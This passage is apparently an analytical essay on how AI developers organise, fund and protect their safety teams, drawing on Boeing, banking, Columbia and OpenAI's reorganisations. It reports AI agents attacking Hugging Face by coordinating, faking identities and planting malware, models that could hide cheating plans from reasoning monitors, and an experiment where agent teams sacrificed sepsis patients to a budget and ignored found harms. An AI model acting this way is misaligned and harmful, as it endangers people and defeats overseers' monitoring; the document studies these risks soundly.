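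The claim about what builders gain is mostly an argument from incentives. Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during its training. They want to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results without noticing. Pausing is also very expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

Builders can also lose from a bad release. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But everyone could see those mistakes at once, and the company bore the loss. The disasters that safety frameworks cover would be rare, might come long after launch and would mostly harm other people. Builders therefore have much less reason to guard against them than against an embarrassing demonstration.

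### Careers and pay

Pressure on checkers is well documented at Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but this work can require them to make decisions against the company's interests.

A panel of experts examined the arrangement under a law passed in 2020, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. It published its findings in 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites.

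Boeing had already reorganised the unit to protect its members. The panel concluded that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and sent the right message about independence. But it still allowed managers to retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking that Boeing used for furloughs.

Some of Boeing's delegated staff told the FAA's expert panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them (CNN, *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*, 2024). Other employees missed an expected raise after they brought up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Managers who decided on pay and promotions typically also investigated safety reports, sometimes including reports about their own part of the company (Skift, *Boeing's Safety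 Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*). Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The FAA later accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

This is good evidence that employees felt pressure and that managers had the means to apply it. It is weaker evidence that the pressure changed decisions, because the panel's headline findings do not include how often staff approved something they would otherwise have rejected.

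Boeing's delegated staff act for a federal agency, and some of them still worried about their pay. Safety staff at an AI company have no agency behind them, so they should be easier to pressure. But experienced AI researchers are in great demand, and someone who can get an equally good job elsewhere within a month has less to fear from a bad appraisal.

Financial regulators addressed this problem in a set of principles for pay at large financial firms, which the Financial Stability Forum (now the Financial Stability Board) published in April 2009, after the financial crisis. Under these principles, staff who control financial and other risks should be independent and have appropriate authority. Their pay should match the importance of their role and not depend on the business areas they oversee.

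Suppose a bank's mortgage desk has a record year because it stopped asking borrowers for proof of income. Under this rule, the risk manager who watches the desk should not get a bigger bonus because of the desk's profits. The requirement that pay should match the role also matters, because a bank could make its risk managers fully independent of the traders and still pay them too little to attract capable people.

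An AI company could easily copy the part of the rule that would stop the executive responsible for launching a model from deciding whether the people testing it get a raise. Keeping the testers' pay independent of the business they oversee is much harder. A large bank has many businesses, so it can link a risk manager's bonus to the whole group's results without making the bonus depend heavily on one desk. At a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, most of the business depends on the same few models that the safety staff are testing. Any shares the staff own give them an interest in releasing those models, whoever appraises their work.

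The company could pay safety staff more in cash and less in shares, though that might put off people who hope to get rich from an early job at a successful start-up. It could also make them hold their shares for many years. They would then bear some of the losses from a disaster, but only if it reduced the company's value before they sold.

### What happened at banks with powerful risk officers

Banking also offers some of the best numbers on whether strong checkers reduce risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the assets of the country's banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they constructed an index from six facts about a bank:

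- whether it had a chief risk officer,
- whether the risk officer was an executive officer,
- whether the risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives,
- how the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay,
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance, and
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

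They compared the index with "tail risk", a bank's exposure to rare, large losses. They measured this as the average fall in the bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the whole sample.

Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next, after adjusting for size, profitability, bad loans and other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk when comparing different banks, and 13.2% lower when comparing each bank with itself over time. The larger effect would reduce the average fall on a very bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis.

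These results do not prove that powerful risk officers made the banks safer, because a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any permanent difference in caution, but not changes in a bank's attitude, such as after a scare. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the entire effect, though they consider the two explanations very difficult to separate. They also found that the banks with the highest tail risk in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk lasts a long time and shapes its controls.

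Ellul and Yerramilli's study also supports giving checkers high status and an attentive board more than it supports keeping them separate from the people they check. They describe their index as a measure of strength and independence, but most of it concerns the risk officer's rank and pay. None of the six facts in it shows directly whether traders could influence the risk officer's appointment or bonus. The study suggests, too, that creating a post is not enough. The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, in the middle of the worst banking crisis in decades.

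When a bank takes a bad risk, its shareholders lose money and its share price falls, so a risk officer who prevents the loss helps shareholders as well as the public. A safety officer at an AI company may have to ask shareholders to give up revenue to protect people outside the company. The banks with stronger controls were also more profitable, but the same may not be true of AI companies.

### The danger of knowing too little

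People who work apart from the builders may hear about problems late, understand them less well and find that nobody waits for their opinion. The Columbia accident, often cited as an argument for independence, also illustrates these drawbacks.

A piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

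The board found that the shuttle programme in effect bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the amount of safety work depended on what the programme could afford. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. Before each launch, he organised a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme, so he was supposed to independently assess his own activities.

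But the safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. In meetings, they could either approve the programme's conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information. A separate budget would have helped only if they had used it to hire people who could check the engineering.

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers had the right expertise but too little influence to get the pictures they requested of the damaged area. Managers refused the request, so the team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The team also had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. NASA was short of independence, information and good communication at the same time, so we cannot tell from the accident which mattered most.

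As examples of better arrangements, the board chose two US Navy programmes, for submarine safety and for nuclear reactors, and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks launches for the US Air Force. All three give technical decisions about safety to engineers who know the systems in detail, and keep those decisions away from managers who have to worry about cost and schedule. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety and decide on exceptions, instead of leaving safety to a separate oversight office.

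The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Its staff followed each launch from the first design requirements, formally told the Air Force before the countdown whether the vehicle was ready, and analysed the flight afterwards. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this kind of checking and 14.6% for commercial ones. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to independent checking, because the rockets, customers and budgets may also have differed, and the board had picked these organisations because they were successful.

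The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and exceptions to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick. The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over every level of safety oversight, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. It did not think that moving the existing safety office within the organisation chart would be enough.

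### Which decisions an AI company could separate

An AI company could copy the engineering authority by taking certain technical judgements away from the people responsible for a launch, such as how to score a dangerous-capability test when a model refuses to answer. Astra crossed the alarm threshold on laboratory knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Another company might leave refusals out or count them as failures, and its launch team would have an obvious reason to prefer that. An authority outside the launch team could set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, and any exception would need its approval.

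This would be harder than in the Navy, where requirements for a submarine hull or a reactor rest on decades of experience. AI developers are still working out what their tests mean, and each generation of models can make an old threshold useless. The authority would need researchers good enough to change the rules often, and the model-building teams want to hire the same people.

A separate group of testers would also need access to more than finished reports. Anthropic's testers had only 24 hours to check Mythos Preview before the company's coding agents could use the model. A separate group could work that quickly only if it already had the tools and permissions and knew whom to ask when something looked strange.

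The Navy's reactor programme keeps its independent staff familiar with daily operations by regularly rotating senior headquarters staff into field positions, while the director serves for at least eight years. An AI company could send safety staff to work with a model-building team for a few months, as long as someone outside that team still decided their appraisals and next job. It would also have to ensure that they did not return to check a filter they had just helped to build.

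Small developers, such as Z.ai with its Safety Center of ten or more people, would struggle to split their safety teams into builders, challengers and auditors. In a team of ten, each group would have three or four members, and one resignation could leave nobody who understood a particular test.

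## Placing safety staff inside research and product teams

A developer with ten safety staff may have to let the same people build safeguards and check them. Some of the largest developers combine the two roles by choice. Integration means placing safety staff inside research or product teams, under the same managers. An integrated expert on biological weapons would attend planning meetings for the next model, see its early test results and report to the person responsible for finishing it.

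### The case for integration

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026. In a memo explaining the merger, which Maxwell Zeff described in *Wired*, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. In a separate statement, Chen said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

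Safety staff need to influence the design of a reasoning model early. These models write out steps before they answer, and a monitor can read the steps to catch a model planning to cheat. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. If a reviewer first saw such a model a month before launch, the company would have to release it without the missing steps or train another one. A safety researcher inside the team could object while the design was still a proposal.

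Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did roughly that. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni posted a link to an outsider's proposal against such designs in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI's research leaders have since said they agree that keeping models open to monitoring takes a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. An outside auditor would have struggled to get that hearing, or even to learn that the question had come up.

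Integrated staff should also be better informed. NASA's safety staff could rarely win an argument about the space shuttle because the engineers knew more about it. Someone who works with an AI model's developers every day sees the failed training runs and odd results that never reach a formal report.

Another problem arises when safety staff review a model only after it is finished. By then, the company has paid for the training, set a launch date and perhaps told its customers. Acting on a serious objection at that point is expensive, and colleagues may come to see the reviewers as people who only cause delays. If the reviewers raise the same objection three months earlier, the builders may be able to fix the problem without moving the launch.

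OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four months after the merger, describes three stages (research, internal use and release) and still requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next one. The early role Chen gives safety staff is therefore in addition to these later checks. OpenAI is less clear about who does the reviews, saying only that its Safety Advisory Group may review the results.

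Supporters of integration also want everyone to share responsibility for safety. If a company has a safety team, its other engineers can easily conclude that safety is that team's job. The technology news site TNW is mostly critical of OpenAI in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but it also argues that a central team can become the place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Banks accept part of this argument, but their three lines model also keeps separate specialists and auditors, whom full integration leaves out.

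### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often and more publicly than any other large developer. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, as *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) reported. Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, Superalignment on controlling future systems smarter than humans, and Preparedness on assessing models for dangers.

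OpenAI's Superalignment team was the first to close. OpenAI announced the team in 2023, pledging it a fifth of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*).

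OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. It closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's new chief economist would take over some of the work, but that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. It lasted until February 2026, when the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Accounts of the team's purpose differ. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the successor to Superalignment. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description about keeping AI systems safe and trustworthy. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the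 story, describes its job as promoting OpenAI's mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A team of seven promoting a mission is very unlikely to have replaced a research group, so OpenAI probably lost little technical safety work by closing it.

OpenAI's Preparedness team changed several times but did not close. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down and become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI said at the time that it had moved all safety governance to the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and promised that they would work together on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro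 to lead AI safety*.

The merger took place in July 2026. All safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment and now vice president of research and safety. In the week of the merger, Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving, and Achiam announced his departure after nine years of safety research. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced Heidecke on an interim basis and reports to Glaese.

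Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left OpenAI that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Bakalar had spent less than a year at the company. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left within weeks too, as OpenAI prepared to go public. The safety departures were therefore part of a wider turnover of executives, and on their own they are weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to get rid of its safety staff.

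### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, senior staff in other teams had taken over the team's work on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

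An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. Engadget apologised for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on August 18.

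The two accounts agree that the work continues, that different senior people are responsible for different dangers, and that Scandinaro no longer runs all of it. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether the people who test for these dangers still form one team. OpenAI has not published a staff list that would settle this, and the answer may depend on what "team" means. A dozen testers who share tools and meet every morning could lose their leader and work much as before, but if they sit in three departments and meet once a month, they are a team mostly in name.

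Preparedness's testers supplied evidence on whether a model had become critically dangerous, but the decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership. TNW therefore overstates the team's power when it argues that under the old structure "a named team owned that call". Breaking up the team would not change who decides, although it could affect the quality of the evidence and how forcefully anyone presents it.

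### Closing a team and ending its work

A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, or keep the team and let the work dwindle. Headcounts give some idea of which has happened. In August 2024, three months after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at the company. He said people had been "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way. Kokotajlo had himself resigned and is a critic of OpenAI, but nobody appears to have published a better count.

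Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, said during Elon Musk's court battle with the company that about 200 people worked on safety there. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* summarises his account of the company's safety groups, which included people who write the rules for model behaviour and people who investigate incidents. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

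The two figures could both be true, because OpenAI could employ many more people on safety in general and still have fewer working on the long-term problems it created Superalignment to address. The phrase "some of the research" also does not specify how much of it stopped.

Safety work survives a reorganisation more easily when a rule requires it. OpenAI's published framework requires tests for dangerous capabilities, so someone has to run them however the company is organised. In early August, days after the reported end of Preparedness, such tests still led the company to slow down its work on Astra. No rule requires a company to study how it would control a system that does not exist yet. If a researcher doing that work joins a team with a launch in six weeks, a reasonable manager will keep giving them more urgent work.

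Meta tried integration earlier. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The team had worked mostly on fairness and similar problems, so it was not a close equivalent of Superalignment or Preparedness.

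Meta's record afterwards was mixed. Within a month the company released Llama Guard, a model that screens what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, along with tests of whether models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Integration should encourage this kind of practical work. But in August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed such conversations.

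Nobody can know whether the old team would have been consulted, or whether it would have stopped this. The approvals do suggest that a bad rule can get past several departments when they share the decision. By 2026 Meta had put its preparedness, red-teaming and alignment staff into a single team, so at least its specialists in the largest dangers were no longer scattered.

### Less leverage

Critics of OpenAI's merger argue that a safety team inside a research organisation has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. If Jain disagrees with a research manager about a model, the dispute now goes to Glaese, who is responsible for both sides and can settle it before anyone more senior hears of it. Glaese may well side with safety, and a vice president with a background in alignment could win arguments in executive meetings that a head of safety would lose or would not be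 there to make. But the arrangement depends heavily on one person, who has to meet deadlines while also reducing risks.

A disagreement over outside access shows how the two duties can conflict. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR, the evaluation nonprofit, to investigate. The Wall Street Journal reported that Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, the safety researcher who served as METR's technical contact, worried that METR would not see enough. Both concerns were legitimate, and OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

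Around the end of September, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The company had been investigating a leak about Astra's design, and its security staff had asked to look at their phones. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. All three deny leaking anything. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a social media post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which she had earlier asked the company to remove.

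OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. A company with separate safety and research departments would also investigate a suspected leak, and no public evidence connects the firings to the merger. The firings may matter more for their effect on the remaining staff. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If that is true of many people, OpenAI will lose much of the early warning that integration should provide, because that warning depends on embedded researchers speaking up.

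Safety warnings could also go unheeded under the old structure, before the merger. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, and the company added no new security measures. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

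### The whole picture and the company's memory

TNW's main objection to splitting up Preparedness was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Some dangers are hard to spot when each team looks at only one subject. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with each other over months, faked identities and planted malware. A cybersecurity specialist might have considered the malware ordinary, and an alignment researcher might have seen the coordination only in a small test. Someone has to assess what the same model could do with all these abilities together.

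OpenAI presumably expects Jain to do this, along with the Safety Advisory Group. That could work if Jain has the time and staff to combine the findings rather than just collect three separate reports.

Companies also lose knowledge when they reorganise. Safety Systems has had three heads since 2024: Lilian Weng, Heidecke and Jain. In October 2026 David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling the company's culture broken. After three and a half years, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

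Much of what safety staff know is never written down. A tester may remember that an earlier model passed an evaluation only because it refused half the questions, or that executives promised to repeat a weak test before the next launch. If that tester leaves in the same month that the team dissolves, no one may be responsible for keeping the promise. Frequent changes also unsettle the people who stay. Some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

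This is mostly an argument against reorganising so often. An independent safety department would lose institutional knowledge just as fast if the company replaced its head every year, and an integrated one could last for a decade. Robinson's complaint also went beyond OpenAI's structure to its habit of releasing systems and then fixing the problems that appear, which he thinks guarantees failures that grow with the systems' abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

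### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Nobody has randomly assigned AI companies to integrate or separate their safety staff. The closest thing to a controlled test is *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI agents, not employees. The experiment is an analogy at best, but it isolates what happens to a safety goal when a manager divides a project into parts, which is very hard to study in a real company.

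Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager split the work into eight pieces, one for each coder. For comparison, a single agent did the whole project.

The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, so half of the sepsis patients would go home and die. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

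The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program caught. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

| Model | Team's drop compared with a single agent | Team's gain from a safety lead | Team's gain from a safety lead and a written specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 29 |
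| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 19 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the average team missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent did. The score measures the agents' priorities more than their skill, since a program that treated everybody would get 100%. Teams of the stronger models mostly put the budget ahead of the patients, while the same model working alone put the patients first.

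Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies that a human manager might also try. In one version, they told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. In others, the coders reviewed each other's work, or separate reviewers did, with or without instructions to look for safety problems. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling the coders to report concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

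Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished system and let that agent change any file, including other coders' work. The best arrangement added a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the project and gave to everyone. Only this combination reliably brought the teams back into the range of single agents.

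The agents' transcripts help explain the gap between teams and single agents. At least one agent noticed that the finished program was missing sick patients in only about 27% of ordinary team runs. Agents often missed the problem because nobody had tried the program on real data. Those that noticed sometimes left it to a colleague, argued that it did not need fixing, or ignored it. Whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. That share is less certain than the gap itself, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but could only observe how the agents behaved within them.

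The written specification seems to have made each coder more cautious, but it did not increase testing. This may be why it was most useful when combined with a lead.

Results were weaker in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between a team and a single agent, at 3 points, while the other models' teams fell 12 to 17 points short. Adding a safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, but the lead and the specification together recovered about two-thirds of the loss. All the models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. Anthropic also employs two of the researchers.

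The safety lead was integrated into the team as a coder, but its duty covered the whole system and it had the power to act on it. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, also with authority over the team. In the tests with Opus 4.1, where they examined this most closely, those teams scored better on ethics than a single agent. A lead could therefore be effective in either position, but making everyone responsible did not work.

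Unlike employees, these agents had no salaries, shares or careers, and no reason to fear the project manager. The manager appointed a safety lead because the researchers had told it to, but a human manager with a launch date to meet could appoint the colleague least likely to object.

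## Money, staff and computing power

Safety teams need money, staff and computing power. A company can withdraw any of the three, sometimes without anyone outside noticing. A manager can also appoint a good safety lead but not provide the staff or computing power to run tests.

A safety team's money pays for salaries, outside specialists and experiments such as biology trials with human participants. In most companies, executives draw up a yearly budget and the board approves it. Executives can cut the team's funding in the next budget or freeze its spending mid-year.

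Senior executives also decide how many people a team may hire, while a research manager often decides what those people work on each month. A company can therefore take staff away from safety work without dismissing anyone. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, it told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). If people leave and the company doesn't replace them, the team shrinks as it would after a cut, but no executive has to announce it.

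Computing power, or compute, means the processors on which a company trains and runs its models. Safety researchers use it to train models with deliberate flaws, run thousands of test conversations and examine what happens inside a large network. Even a well-funded team can't simply rent processors elsewhere, because to study an unreleased model there, the company would have to let the model leave its own servers.

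In 2024, OpenAI's leadership reassessed the compute budget every quarter, so a safety team could lose most of its processors within three months while all its members kept their jobs and salaries. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects.

In June 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the world would not have enough compute to meet demand, and suggested that the developer with the most would win if models kept improving at a similar pace everywhere (Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*). Safety experiments at OpenAI therefore compete with other work for processors. The European code of practice calls for suitable resources for staff who manage the largest risks, but it doesn't specify an amount.

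### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A pledge is a public promise of resources, a budget is what the company sets aside for a given period, and actual use is what the team spends or runs. A company might pledge 1,000 processors, budget 300 for the first year, and let the team use 200 because it needed the other 100 for a product launch. All three figures would be accurate, but the company would probably publicise the 1,000.

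On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, wrote that this was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

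The team's plan needed a lot of compute because it involved building an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then running it on a vast scale. The system would eventually do much of the work that would otherwise take thousands of people.

OpenAI promised less than many readers probably assumed. "Secured to date" covered only the compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of compute the company "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if later purchases would count too. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not to the Superalignment team. It called Superalignment its main research bet, but expected many other teams to contribute.

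Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, which would make the pledge worth 20 units. If the company's total then grew to 500 units, it could keep the pledge with only 4% of its compute.

Even the 20 units were uncertain. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. At 5 units a year, the team would get 1% of a 500-unit total.

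In May 2024 about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. It got much less in the regular quarterly budget, and leadership routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

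The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the dismissal as a director, and he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. By this account, the team's resources depended heavily on his standing with his colleagues. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean OpenAI never put the pledge into its budget.

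All these people spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI has not released figures that would confirm or refute their accounts. They still agreed on the main point, and Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

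OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They also said they would emphasise testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. According to Kahn's description of the post, they did not address the 20%.

Outsiders can't prove that OpenAI had broken its literal promise by May 2024. It closed the team ten months into a four-year pledge, and it could in theory have saved most of the compute for the end or counted alignment work by other teams. This defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had set a schedule for the compute. Without one, nobody could check the pledge until its final year, which made it little use to researchers who needed processors sooner.

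In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the earlier one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the figure is the compute needed for a new system that monitors the company's models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is added to the compute the monitored models use. It is not a fifth of OpenAI's processors, budget or researchers. If a company uses 1,000 units of compute and monitors 300 of them, a 20% overhead adds 60 units, or 6% of the original total.

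The monitoring system starts with detectors that need little computing power and scan a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents to investigate. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for all use of Astra. It also applies to some training and testing of other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The monitoring rule may protect the monitor's compute better than the 2023 pledge protected Superalignment's. The Superalignment team had to ask for processors and could be refused. Under the monitoring rule, a research team that wants to run Astra must also run the monitor, so it has a reason to find the processors the monitor needs.

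### Ways to protect a budget

A company that wanted to make its promises harder to break could choose from several arrangements, or combine them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | The team gets a set percentage of the company's money or compute each period | Managers can argue about what the total includes and what counts as safety |
| Multi-year grant | The team gets a set amount for several years | The grant shrinks relative to a growing company, and executives may still cancel it |
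| Board-approved budget | Executives need the directors' consent to cut it | Directors have to notice when the team does not receive what they approved |
| Outside money | A foundation, government or donor pays | Money alone does not give researchers access to the company's models or processors |
| Condition on other work | Training or release cannot go ahead without the safety measure | It protects only the measures that the rule names |

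OpenAI's 2023 pledge was part share and part grant. The company stated it as a percentage, which suggested that it would grow with the business, but fixed the total on one date. As with any grant, the pledge would not have kept pace with the company's growth, and the team also faced a dispute over how to calculate the percentage.

A true fixed share would solve the problem of growth, but it would encourage relabelling. If a company promised 10% of its compute to safety and fell short, the easiest remedy would be to reclassify the filters on its chatbot as safety research and report 10% without running any extra experiments. A fixed share also would not adjust to need. A company that had just found a serious flaw in its monitoring might need to use 30% of its compute for a few months, but a manager could point to the 10% as proof that the team already had enough.

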